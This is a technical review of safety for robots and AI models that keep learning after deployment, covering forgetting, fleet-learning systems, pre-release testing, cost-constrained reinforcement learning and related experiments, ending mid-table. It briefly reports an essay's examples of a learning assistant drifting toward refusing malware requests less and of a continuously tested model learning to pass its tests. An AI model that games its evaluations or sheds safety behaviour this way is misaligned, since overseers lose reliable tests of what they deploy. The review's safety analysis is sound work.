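# Keeping robots safe while they go on learning after deployment

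## What changes when a robot keeps learning after release

A learned robot controller, usually called a policy, is a program that engineers produce by training instead of writing out its rules. It takes in what the robot senses, such as camera images and joint angles, and outputs the robot's next action. Engineers usually finish training and testing the policy before the robot goes to work, then ship copies, called frozen policies, that stay the same until people replace them.

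Some robots now keep learning after release. Their makers collect data from robots in service, train on it, and change the policy, or the memory, skills and code around it, while the robots keep working. Any such lasting change counts as an update. An update can fix a fault or add an ability, but it can also remove a safe behavior that the robot had when it passed its tests. No one can yet reliably tell which has happened by inspecting the network.

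### How a policy learns, and how it forgets

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. For a household robot loading a dishwasher, the state is what the policy receives at a given moment: the camera picture, the position of the arm and the instruction. The action is the next short stretch of movement. The reward is a number given afterwards, and training makes behaviour that led to higher rewards more likely. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this set-up on real two-armed robots, with a reward of 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise.

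Training usually gives less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor γ just below 1, a success after T steps is worth γ^T at the start. If γ is 0.99, for example, loading a dishwasher in 100 steps is worth 0.37, and loading it in 200 steps is worth 0.13. A robot trained to maximize the sum of these discounted rewards learns to hurry. Cracking a plate or nearly hitting a child's hand does not lower the sum unless somebody adds a penalty for it.

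Many general-purpose robots now run a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Developers typically take a network already trained on internet images and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot demonstrations, as *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes. To teach the robot a new job, they fine-tune the network by continuing its training on a smaller set of new examples. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

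Old and new skills share the same weights, so a change that improves one skill can ruin another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Zhu, Hong and colleagues measured it on real robot arms in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026). They trained one model on five single-arm tasks in turn, then scored it on all five out of 100. It scored 85 on the newest task, but its score had dropped to 20 on the first and 0 on the second. Its average was 31.4, compared with 86.9 for models that had learned one task each.

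Mixing stored examples from earlier tasks into each new round of training, a method called experience replay, raised the average to 97.2. A store holding 2% of the collected demonstrations was enough to prevent any average loss on earlier tasks. But scores on those tasks fell by about 21 points when only one training batch in twenty came from the store. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* reports a similar benefit from replay in simulated tests. On one set of tasks, two large pretrained models forgot almost nothing with replay, but their success on earlier tasks fell by roughly 70 to 75 percentage points without it.

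These scores measure whether a robot can still do its jobs, and they may not show whether it still slows down near a person. *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), cites simulated experiments by Coursey and colleagues in which reducing forgetting did not reliably preserve safety. Replay retrains a robot only on stored examples, so it can miss safe behavior that no one thought to store.

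### Where the learning happens

A robot can learn on board, with its weights changing as it works and no one checking what it has learned before it next acts. Two robots that were identical when they left the factory will come to behave differently. Safety engineers in the car industry are wary of this. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, call unsupervised learning at runtime "a whole additional category of challenges" and limit their analysis to systems trained offline. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey, objects that a car's safety would come to depend on how its owner used it. It recommends regular offline learning and updates instead, modelled on Germany's periodic vehicle inspection.

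Most fielded systems learn centrally. The robots collect experience, a computer elsewhere trains on it, and a new version goes back to the fleet, the group of machines that run versions of the same policy and take updates from a common source. Robot cars work this way, and the policy in the car does not change between updates. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the robotaxi company's process. A second AI model, the Critic, flags poor driving in the fleet's logs. Waymo generates better alternatives to the flagged behaviour, trains on them, and tests the result in simulation, where the Critic checks the fix. Waymo puts the new version on the road only after its safety review has found no unreasonable risk.

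Cars with a human at the wheel can provide data for the same kind of loop. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses logs of driver takeovers to work out what the system should have done just before each one, then trains the driving model on that, with over-the-air delivery in mind. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) recommends that cars prioritize recording informative events, such as emergency braking and close encounters. Outside driving, Wang and colleagues ran a shared policy on 16 robots, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96.

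A robot can also change while its weights stay the same. Zhou and colleagues use "harness" to mean the parts around the learned models, including memory, callable skills and controller code. One system they describe, ViReSkill, stores successful plans and control code so that a robot can reuse them. Another, DROC, stores people's spoken or written corrections and retrieves them later. A more ordinary example is a robotaxi's street map. Waymo updates its map continuously, and the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens it to a "mental memory".

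Changes to a robot's memory are easier to undo than changes to its network's weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay about chat and coding models from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from a model's memory, but no one knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its weights. Changes to memory can still be unsafe, because a robot with open-ended skills (skills it acquires from instructions or experience and that nobody listed in advance) can pick up an ability that no test covered, even if its network has not changed since testing.

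### Why a test result expires

The Oxford essay's main argument is that a safety test covers only the model that was tested. Evaluators test a model, M, and write a report before M goes into use. The report is informative because the model in use is the same one they tested. Once the weights change during use, people interact with M′, then M″, and the report describes a model that no longer exists.

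The essay gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malware in testing. In use, some people push back on its refusals, and most of them turn out to have legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it learns to refuse less, even though no one attacked it or decided on the change. A delivery robot could change in the same way. It waits for pedestrians, they wave it on, deliveries speed up, and after some thousands of trips it waits less. The same network weights carry both safety behaviour and skill, so aggressive learning can overwrite either. The collapse that Zhu and colleagues recorded took only a few rounds of careless fine-tuning.

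According to the essay, a model that is tested continuously may learn to pass the tests if it also learns from them. The alternatives the essay lists include limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state, keeping detailed logs of what it learned, and using separate components for stable safety behaviour and for learning. The essay describes none of these as fully developed.

Central learning avoids much of this problem because, according to the essay, a test of a frozen model stays valid until the next update. The benefit depends on how long a proper test takes compared with the time between updates. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool, takes one and a half to two hours to release a model, collect data and release the next update. No physical tests on robots could keep that pace, so a central learner that updates often enough has the same problem as a robot that learns on its own.

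### The case against freezing

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue the opposite. The usual practice, which they call "train-then-fix", is to train a policy, freeze it, and retrain it when it gets bad enough. In their view this only postpones the problem, because the world a policy meets after release changes in four ways. The policy's own actions alter its surroundings. Conditions shift for outside reasons such as seasons or ageing hardware. People change what they want from the system, sometimes because safety rules have changed. And situations arise that never came up in training. Joints wear and accuracy drifts even in an industrial arm that repeats one movement all day, which seems ideal for a frozen policy.

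A simulated pendulum illustrates the point. A learner applies torque to a hinged rod to swing it upright and hold it there, in a single run of 250,000 steps without resets. In one version the hinge rusts, so friction grows throughout the run. The experimenters took snapshots of the learner's policy every 30,000 steps and ran them without further learning. The later snapshots matched the learner on the ordinary pendulum but fell behind it on the rusting one, because a policy trained at low friction had never learned the larger torques that a stiff hinge needs. The pattern held across 30 runs.

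This is good evidence that frozen policies decay, but weaker evidence about safety. The pendulum task gives an exact reward at every step, and a falling rod hurts nobody. The paper's two commercial successes are Cursor Tab and the system that matches drivers to riders at Lyft, the ride-hailing company, where a mistake leads to a rejected suggestion or a longer wait. Behdin and colleagues also limit their claim to cases where a trustworthy reward signal continues after release. They concede that a robot vacuum cleaner in a home gets sporadic feedback at best, and that a worn sensor can corrupt the learning signal. This condition is hard to meet for a robot near people. The dishwasher robot may get a reliable signal that the dishes are in, but it gets no such signal for a near miss.

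Behdin and colleagues still have a serious answer to the safety objection. A frozen policy either degrades, perhaps dangerously, or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. In the Oxford essay's terms, a test covers a model M in a world W. The test report can become out of date if M changes, which is the essay's concern, or if W changes, which is what worries Behdin and colleagues.

A robot's risk can change even when its policy is left alone, because its parts wear and its surroundings change. Wear is mostly gradual, and engineers who watch the fleet can often see it coming, whereas a few rounds of fine-tuning wiped out a working skill. When the world changes suddenly, a learning robot has little advantage at first, because it needs experience of the new situation before it can adapt. For machines that can injure people, this favours updating often but checking what the robot has learned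 before it acts on it. Nolte and colleagues take a compatible position from safety engineering. They say makers must monitor vehicles in the field, reassess the risk and send updates when an assumption fails, and in severe cases ground the fleet until they have a fix. Vehicle regulation was moving in this direction some years ago. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reproduces the record of a UN session at which a carmakers' representative agreed that when AI software is relevant to a vehicle's approval, a new version must itself be approved before deployment.

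### Where each safeguard acts

The safeguards catch bad updates at different stages. A cost limit acts during training by capping the average amount of a defined harm that the policy may cause. It is separate from the reward, so the robot cannot make up for breaking more things by working faster. Certification acts before any robot tries a proposed update, and requires a mathematical or statistical argument that the changed policy meets a stated safety standard. A completed version must pass the acceptance test before robots run it. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), for instance, describes twelve criteria that the company applies before safety-relevant software updates.

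Staged rollout sends an update to a small part of the fleet first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. While the robot runs, a shield outside the policy checks each action and replaces any it classifies as unsafe, as Waymo's onboard validation layer does with planned paths. A backup controller, simpler and more trusted than the policy, takes over when the policy nears a danger. Checks after release look for regressions, cases in which the new version does worse at something the old one did well, and can lead to a rollback to the earlier version. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025) finds that few studies demonstrate such rollbacks. The law can require approval before an update ships or a recall after it has gone wrong.

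## Two robot fleets that learn while they work

In 2026 the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot and its research partners published three systems in which robots supply the data for retraining their own policy as they work. *SOP* (Scalable Online Post-training) introduced the basic loop in January. Ten two-armed robots folded laundry, assembled boxes and restocked shelves while a central computer trained their shared policy and sent the updated version back to them. In May Wang and colleagues added a new learning method to that loop. *Learning from Fleet Experience* extended fleet learning to 96 robots in October.

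A comparison in *SOP* shows why a company would want robots to learn while they work. Adding 80 hours of human demonstrations to one model's training data raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%. Three hours of learning from the robots' own work, with people correcting mistakes, raised it to 80.0% from much the same starting point. Working robots run into the particular mistakes their policy makes, which demonstrators cannot foresee.

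### Sixteen robots and one learner

Wang and colleagues first trained a vision-language-action model to imitate 337 hours of human demonstrations. They kept one copy of the trained model, the reference policy, fixed for the rest of the experiment.

The next stage was reinforcement learning on recordings alone. The 652 hours of recordings consisted of the demonstrations, 128 hours of attempts by earlier policies, and 188 hours in which operators deliberately explored ways of failing. Failures made up about a third of the total.

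Four of the 16 robots then restocked grocery shelves and coolers, while the other 12 worked in groups of three on brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes. A person could take over whenever an attempt seemed to need correcting. After each attempt, the robot uploaded the recording to the central learner's replay buffer, where it was stored for experience replay. The learner took about half of each training batch from the old recordings and half from the new ones. After every 50 training steps (a step is one adjustment of the network's weights), it sent the updated policy to all 16 robots, which loaded it before their next attempt. This phase produced about 60 robot-hours of experience in four hours.

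In a separate eight-hour run, the median attempt reached the learner in 41 seconds, and the median robot received a new version 38 seconds after it was published. A single attempt at making tea takes three to five minutes, so even one physical trial of a new version would take several times longer than delivering it. The published algorithm includes no such trial and deploys the new version to every robot directly after the fiftieth training step. The appendices, which cover settings, data handling and delivery times, don't describe any test before deployment either.

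### What the value model estimates

A single reward after several minutes gives little guidance about the thousands of commands that came before it. Wang and colleagues therefore train a second model to estimate, partway through an attempt, how well the attempt will end. This value model stays on the central computer, and only the policy goes to the robots.

The policy outputs movements in one-second stretches of 30 commands. Write s for the state, a for one such movement, and Q(s, a) for the discounted reward that the value model expects after movement a in state s. Training pushes each Q towards this target:

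target = r + γ^30 · V_τ(s′)

Here r is the reward earned during that second, which is 0 unless the attempt has just succeeded, and s′ is the state one second later. V_τ(s′) summarizes how good the recorded movements from states like s′ are. It is a quantile of their estimated values rather than an average, meaning the level that a share τ of those values does not exceed. Suppose seven of ten recorded movements have an estimated value of 0.2 and three have 0.9. The average is 0.41, but with τ at 0.8 the quantile is 0.9, so the rare good movements determine the estimate. When the experimenters replaced the quantile with a more conventional weighted average, the score on the long tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78.

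The method lowers τ where the estimates are scattered. During fleet learning, within fixed limits,

τ = 0.9 − 0.3h

where h measures the scatter and runs from 0 to 1. In the earlier phase, on recordings, the first number was 0.6, so the estimates became more optimistic once the robots were at work. As a brake on that optimism, the system keeps two versions of Q and uses the lower one.

The discount factor γ is 0.9999, which is close to 1 but still rewards speed. At 30 commands a second, a success after three minutes is worth 0.58 at the start of the task, and a success after five minutes is worth 0.41. On the long tasks, the trained robots were on average 24 seconds faster than the reference policy, which Wang and colleagues attribute to fewer hesitations and retries. But the reward does not distinguish clumsy hesitations from prudent ones, and these tasks include slicing fruit and pouring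 hot water.

### An update tied to a fixed reference

With the estimates in hand, the learner changes the policy. It aims at a new policy π* that reweights the reference policy π_ref:

π*(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and λ sets how strongly the new policy favors high-value movements over the reference policy's habits. A large λ keeps the new policy close to the reference. Wang and colleagues set it to 2. If the reference policy is equally likely to make two movements, one with an estimated value of 0.9 and the other 0.5, the new policy should make the better one about 22% more often. Values lie roughly between 0 and 1, so the odds between any two movements can shift by a factor of about 1.65 at most. Each shift is small, but they add up over the some 240 such choices in a four-minute task.

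The policy generates each movement by starting from random noise and refining it in small steps. Write f for the direction of refinement at stage w, which runs from 0 to 1. Training then minimizes

∫ ‖ 2(f_new − f_ref) / σ_w + σ_w · g_w ‖² dw

averaged over many states. The number σ_w scales the noise at each stage, and g_w carries information back from the finished movement about which way to change it to raise Q. Where no change would raise Q, g_w is 0 and the sum is smallest when f_new equals f_ref. The policy should therefore leave the reference only where the value model favors something else.

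Training every version of the policy to stay close to the same fixed reference helps with safety, because a policy kept close only to its previous version could drift far in many small steps. This resembles the Oxford essay's proposal to limit how far a model may drift from its tested state. But the reference policy was a starting point for learning, and no one had certified it as safe. If it occasionally makes a rough movement that also saves time, the formula makes that movement more common. Training also only approximates the formula, and Wang and colleagues do not report how far the final policy had moved from the reference.

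### Scores

The experimenters compared the method with three others. One only imitates demonstrations. RECAP labels recorded actions as better or worse than expected and trains the policy to produce the better ones. In HG-DAgger, people take over when a robot is about to fail, and the policy learns from their corrections.

| Training method | Four shelf tasks | Four long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
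| Imitation only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Wang and colleagues, before fleet learning | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Wang and colleagues, after fleet learning | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The overall 0.95 combines two kinds of score, so it does not mean that 95% of attempts succeeded. The shelf scores are success rates. On the long tasks, human judges marked each sub-step and gave half marks for a flawed or repeated one, so a robot that fails one step in eight still scores 0.875.

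No task scored lower after fleet learning than before it, which is the paper's best evidence against forgetting. But this compares only the start and end of the run, and nobody scored the many versions the robots ran in between. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many trials each score is based on, so a gap of two or three points may mean little.

### Ninety-six robots that copy their own successes

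*Learning from Fleet Experience*, by a team from Tsinghua University, AgiBot and the computing company Infinigence AI, uses no value model. It trains a separate policy for each of five tabletop tasks. The hardest is phone packaging, in which the robot puts a manual, cable, charger, case and phone into a box and closes the lid. Demonstrations and then human corrections raised the success rate on this task from 1.7% to 79.2%. After that, people labelled each attempt a success or a failure, reset the table and monitored safety, but supplied no more movements for the robot to copy.

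Successful attempts go into a shared store, and the policy learns to imitate them. The software uses failures to choose which parts to emphasize, because imitating every part equally would waste effort on steps that already work. If the lid topples over, for example, the software takes up to three seconds of the recording, ending a third of a second before the attempt stopped. It compares the camera images and joint positions with those in the stored successes, allowing for differences in speed, and picks the ten closest stretches, each from a different attempt. It then adds a second on either side, because the movements before and after the match also matter. Many of these stretches will come from other robots.

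Movements inside the chosen stretches come up more often in later training. Each stored movement has a priority w, which changes after every search:

w_new = 0.88 · w_old + m

Here m is the share of the movement that lies inside each chosen stretch, summed over all the stretches. The chance of training on a movement is its priority w divided by the sum of all the priorities. A boost halves after five or six further searches, so the extra training on a failure soon fades once the failure stops recurring. The policy never imitates movements from failed attempts.

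The team tested each final policy in 120 attempts without human help, 60 on each of two robots that had contributed no training data. The last column gives the success rate of six people operating the robots remotely.

| Task | Robots in training | Before | After | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Clothes folding | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
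| Phone charging | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Stool assembly | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Phone packaging | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

Both test robots packed the phone correctly 59 times out of 60. Neither robot was part of the training fleet, which makes this a better test than most, because two machines of the same model differ in wear and calibration.

The 96-robot run took most of a working day and produced 9,834 attempts. The team recorded 30 faults on 22 robots. Some affected several robots at once, so there were 19 separate events, or one every 22 minutes. Most of the faults began with a computer or network problem such as exhausted memory, nine with hardware such as joints, batteries or sensors, and two with a robot that was not ready. Together they took up 1.3% of robot time. These figures cover breakdowns that interrupt learning and don't measure how often a robot hit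 something.

One protection in the system does concern movement. The policy runs on cloud servers, so a reply can arrive after a robot's control program has crashed and restarted. The new program discards that reply, because it would move the arm based on an outdated view of the scene. This check prevents outdated movements but doesn't test whether a movement is safe.

### Updates that made the policy worse

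Those scores come from the largest fleets. The smallest fleet finished below its starting policy on all five tasks, though by less than three points on two of them. The phone charging score fell from 60.0% to 40.0% with two robots. The phone packaging score fell from 79.2% to 50.8% with four robots and to 70.8% with eight. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that small fleets may collect too narrow a range of successes to match the failures they encounter.

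The method's settings also mattered. With 16 robots, the standard version raised phone packaging to 86.7%. Without the search for relevant successes, the result was 64.2%, again worse than no learning at all. Sending out new weights every 100 training steps instead of every 500 gave 75.0%, also below the starting level. More frequent updates can therefore be worse, but steps differ in size between systems, so this doesn't show that the 50-step interval used by Wang and colleagues is too short.

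The team found these regressions in trials held after training had ended. The description of the system, including its appendices, mentions no step that compares a new version with the old one before the new weights take over. Robots in the small fleets therefore went on working with policies that were getting worse. Even a crude acceptance test would probably have caught a fall from 79% to 51%. Testing every version with 120 packaging attempts would be impractical, because at two to three minutes each they take four to six robot-hours, not counting resets. Testing once, at the end of a seven- or eight-hour training run, is practical, and the team did it for research purposes. They could have used the same trials to decide whether the new policy should replace the old one.

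### What restrains an update

Without a test before release, these systems depend on looser restraints, such as the fixed reference policy and frozen parts of the network. During fleet learning, Wang and colleagues trained only the part of the policy that generates movement and froze the part that interprets images and language. *SOP* froze the language part but kept training vision. *Learning from Fleet Experience* freezes a copy of the vision network for its searches but describes no frozen part in the policy itself. Freezing should protect a robot's ability to recognize a cup or follow an instruction, but it does not protect the way the robot moves, because speed, force and distance come from the part that keeps learning.

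Outcome labels can keep a policy from learning some unsafe behavior. The evaluation rules in *Learning from Fleet Experience* count an attempt as failed if the robot knocks over the vase, drops the screwdriver or pokes the table. If operators label training attempts by the same rules, the policy never imitates an attempt that broke one. But a label covers only what the rules mention and the operator notices, so a successful attempt that included a near miss can still enter the store of examples. The labels of Wang and colleagues are coarser because they don't distinguish between kinds of failure, so a scald and a timeout would both be labeled 0.

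All of this gets harder when a robot's set of skills is open-ended. A reference policy trained on eight tasks is a poor anchor for a ninth, so someone has to record new demonstrations and train a new reference, which changes the anchor. Someone also has to decide what counts as success for each new skill, including which kinds of roughness make it a failure. *SOP* lists the continual addition of skills without catastrophic forgetting as an open question. It remains open in both later systems, which worked with a fixed list of tasks.

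### Human takeover and its limits

People take over a robot to stop a bad movement and to give the policy a better one to learn from. *Learning from Fleet Experience* has the most detailed figures on takeover, because its policies went through a phase of human correction before the robots began learning from one another. In the successful attempts kept from that phase, people were in control for 40% to 75% of the recorded frames, depending on the task.

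Corrections can also make a policy worse. When the team trained on corrections from a single robot, the score on stool assembly fell from 63.3% to 1.7%. The team thinks the policy probably fitted itself to one workstation and one operator's habits. Corrections from four or eight robots raised the score to 80.0%, but with 16 it dropped back to 63.3%. The team suggests that people's limited capacity to watch and intervene may explain the drop. When six of the operators packed phones by remote control, their individual success rates ranged from 25% to 95%. Stopping an arm is easier than packing a phone with it, but these figures are a reason not to treat the operator as a perfect backup.

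The design of Wang and colleagues has a subtler problem, which follows from their formulas although no one has measured it. The learner stores a human correction like any other movement and rewards it according to how the attempt ended. Suppose the arm swings towards a glass, a person takes over, and the cocktail gets made. The rescue is now the best recorded movement from the state just before the collision. Because the quantile picks out the best recorded movements, that state gets a high value, and the swing that led to it loses little. The policy may learn to make the rescue itself, which is the intended benefit. But it may also learn that near misses are harmless, which is true only while someone is watching. A penalty for each takeover would address this, but the published reward has none.

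In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the robots went on improving without human corrections, while operators still monitored safety. A fleet can therefore grow without adding skilled teleoperators at the same rate, but the work of monitoring safety does not shrink in the same way. An average of 65 robots were moving at once and 24 attempts ended every minute, so the operators already had plenty to label and reset. They also knew what each of the five tasks should look like, which is harder to know for a skill the robot has only just learned.

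### What the experiments did not measure

Both experiments measured task success, and the first also measured speed. Neither reports contact forces, near misses, damage or injuries, or tracks regressions from one version to the next. Wang and colleagues do not say how often people took over, although takeovers per hour would have been a rough safety measure and taken no extra effort to collect. They acknowledge as a limitation that their method does not explicitly model execution safety.

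This is defensible at a staffed research site, where the operators expected odd behaviour and could step in. The risk changes when the same loop runs among people who have not agreed to supervise it. In the eight-hour run, 99% of updates reached a robot within 55 seconds. A bad update would reach nearly the whole fleet before any robot had finished making a pot of tea with it, and neither paper describes a staged rollout or an automatic rollback.

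### Learning robots on the market

AgiBot hopes to take its system well beyond the research site. In announcing it, Wang and colleagues imagine a kitchen assistant that brews tea in the morning and mixes cocktails at night, and fleets that learn in homes, stores and factories. The announcement describes the loop from robot to learner and back but mentions no check on new versions.

The company had already taken reinforcement learning into a factory. Payne (2025), in *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics*, describes a pilot production line with the manufacturer Longcheer Technology. AgiBot says robots on the line can learn new skills within tens of minutes and then perform without degradation. Ubergizmo (2025) reports that AgiBot validated the system under near-production conditions on a live line. That validation covers only the system as it was during the pilot. According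 to I-Connect007's *AgiBot Achieves First Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning in Industrial Robotics*, a change of product requires "standardized deployment steps", which could mean a thorough acceptance test or just an installation routine.

Other makers involve people in the robots' learning. Reimagine Robotics lets workers show a robot a task, watch it try and correct it on the spot, according to Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026). The worker can see whether the correction worked, but not whether it made the robot worse at a task it will do next week. Stevens's *Data centers to factory floors* (2026) reports that Walden Robotics builds factory robots that keep learning in deployment and ask for help. If a robot asks only when its policy is uncertain, it won't ask when it has lost a safe habit but the policy is as certain as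 before.

The humanoid maker Unitree is developing Unitree Rehearsal, a system in which AI writes the robots' code and simulations. TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* reports that people will still give feedback and assess performance. Unitree eventually aims to automate as much of the upgrade process as it can, which would leave less of that assessment to people.

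## Learning under a cost limit: damaged robots and a coffee mug

The reward that Wang and colleagues used did not account for hard knocks or near misses. Engineers could subtract a penalty for each knock, but they would then have to decide how many finished tasks a broken glass is worth. With a cost limit, they instead decide how many knocks to allow, and training searches for the most successful policy that stays within that limit.

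### How a limit becomes a price

The mathematical form of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions and rewards, and assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost c at each step and a limit d. Write J_r(π) for the expected discounted sum of rewards under policy π, and J_c(π) for the same sum of costs. The problem is then:

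maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

A robot can have several costs, each with its own limit. Training algorithms usually can't solve this directly, so many of them use a Lagrange multiplier, a price λ on cost that changes during training. The policy learns to maximize J_r − λ(J_c − d). After each round, the software measures the cost and adjusts the price, with α setting the speed:

λ_new = max(0, λ + α(J_c − d))

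Suppose a dishwasher robot can work in two ways. The hurried way earns a reward of 10 and causes 45 hard knocks per 100 loads. The careful way earns 6 and causes 15. The limit is 25 knocks, λ starts at 0, and α is 0.002.

| Round | Price λ | Hurried: 10 − 45λ | Careful: 6 − 15λ | Robot works | Knocks | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | hurriedly | 45 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 8.2 | 5.4 | hurriedly | 45 | 0.08 |
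| 3 | 0.08 | 6.4 | 4.8 | hurriedly | 45 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 4.6 | 4.2 | hurriedly | 45 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 2.8 | 3.6 | carefully | 15 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 3.7 | 3.9 | carefully | 15 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 4.6 | 4.2 | hurriedly | 45 | 0.16 |

From here the robot repeats a cycle of one hurried round and two careful ones, which averages exactly 25 knocks per round. A real policy changes more gradually, so the swings would be smaller. But the robot exceeds the limit for four rounds before the penalty for knocks rises enough to make it careful, and after that it meets the limit only on average.

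Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, showed why a fixed penalty is a poor substitute for a cost limit. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot collected rewards but spent far too much time outside the safe zone. With a weight of 5, it mostly stayed inside but never learned to earn any reward.

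CPO, the paper's own method, recalculates the multiplier from scratch at every update so that the next policy should already respect the limit. It also keeps each new policy within a small distance δ of the last one. The paper compares CPO with the gradual multiplier adjustment described above, which roughly respected the limit until the four-legged robot learned to run, at around the 350th round of training. Cost then spiked because the multiplier could not rise quickly enough to offset the new ability, a problem that could recur in robots that keep acquiring abilities.

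CPO comes with a guarantee about how far one update can overshoot:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest expected change in future cost, in any state, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses all the later ones. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the permitted overshoot is 1,400 times ε. CPO stayed far closer to the limit in the experiments, so the bound is of little use for predicting what a robot will actually do.

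### Missing legs and a mug in the way

These methods assume that the robot's body and job stay the same. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues at Vanderbilt University used three simulated robots to test what happens when these change.

The half-cheetah is a flat, two-legged runner. It receives a reward for moving forward and a cost of 1 for every time step in which it moves faster than 3.21 metres per second. Every million time steps, the experimenters remove a leg or put one back. The robot goes through eight phases: intact, no back leg, intact, no front leg, no back leg, intact, no front leg, intact. The four-legged "ant" follows the same schedule but loses both front legs or both back legs, and its speed limit is 2.62 metres per second.

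The third robot is an arm that turns off a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer. It practises each task for two million time steps, then repeats all three. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its target. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lies flat. Tipping the mug doesn't end the attempt, so the total cost keeps growing until the arm sets the mug upright or the attempt ends after 500 steps.

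The speed limits and the rule about the mug never change, so if cost rises after a task change, the policy has either lost safe behavior it had learned or failed to carry it over to the new conditions. The experimenters also made the problem easier than it would be in a home by signaling each task change to the learning software.

### Eight ways to train the robots

The baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that ignores cost. CPO, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and CPPO-PID used a cost limit, which the experimenters set at 25. CPPO-PID also raises the penalty on cost when cost is climbing or has stayed too high for a while. Experience replay and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protected old skills but ignored cost.

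EWC makes it expensive to change the weights that mattered most for an earlier task. Training minimizes:

loss on the new task + Σ (κ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ_i*)²

The sum runs over all the weights. θ_i is the current value of a weight, θ_i* is its value at the end of the earlier task, and κ sets the overall strength of the protection. F_i measures the weight's importance. To estimate it, the software takes recorded actions from the earlier task, calculates how much a small change in the weight would alter the log-probability of each action, then squares and averages the results. Moving a weight with an importance of 10 away from its earlier value adds 100 times as much to the sum as moving a weight with an importance of 0.1 by the same amount.

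But F_i measures importance for reproducing the old behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was safe. Coursey and colleagues therefore proposed two modifications. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward, so that the behaviour EWC protects should be safe to begin with. Cost-Fisher EWC changes the importance measure instead, dividing each recorded action's contribution by c + 1. An action taken while the mug lies flat counts for 1/91 as much as one taken while it stands upright. This weighting should preserve the policy's safe behaviour while letting the rest change.

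### What the robots remembered

Each result averages five training runs. Reward is measured over the last 20 attempts at each task. Cost is the total for each visit to a task, including failures during learning. Forgetting is the drop in reward between leaving a task and returning to it, as a share of the range the reward had covered. The experimenters could not run experience replay on the ant or the arm because it ran out of memory.

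| Method | Half-cheetah reward | Forgetting | Cost | Ant reward | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| PPO with multiplier | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
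| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |

The cost limits cut the cost by about nine tenths on both runners, and Safe EWC had the lowest cost on each. CPO also forgot much more. EWC without a cost term barely reduced speeding on the half-cheetah, and speeding was higher with it on the ant, so protecting a robot's skill at a job did not protect its habit of doing the job safely.

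Some costs were low because the robot ran poorly. The half-cheetah trained with experience replay rarely broke the speed limit because it had hardly learned to run. Damage also lowered the cost. Under PPO, the half-cheetah's cost was about 900 per visit without its front leg and about 20,000 when intact, so repairing it made it more dangerous.

For the arm, the experimenters used the success rate instead of the reward, and calculated forgetting from it too.

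| Method | Success rate | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
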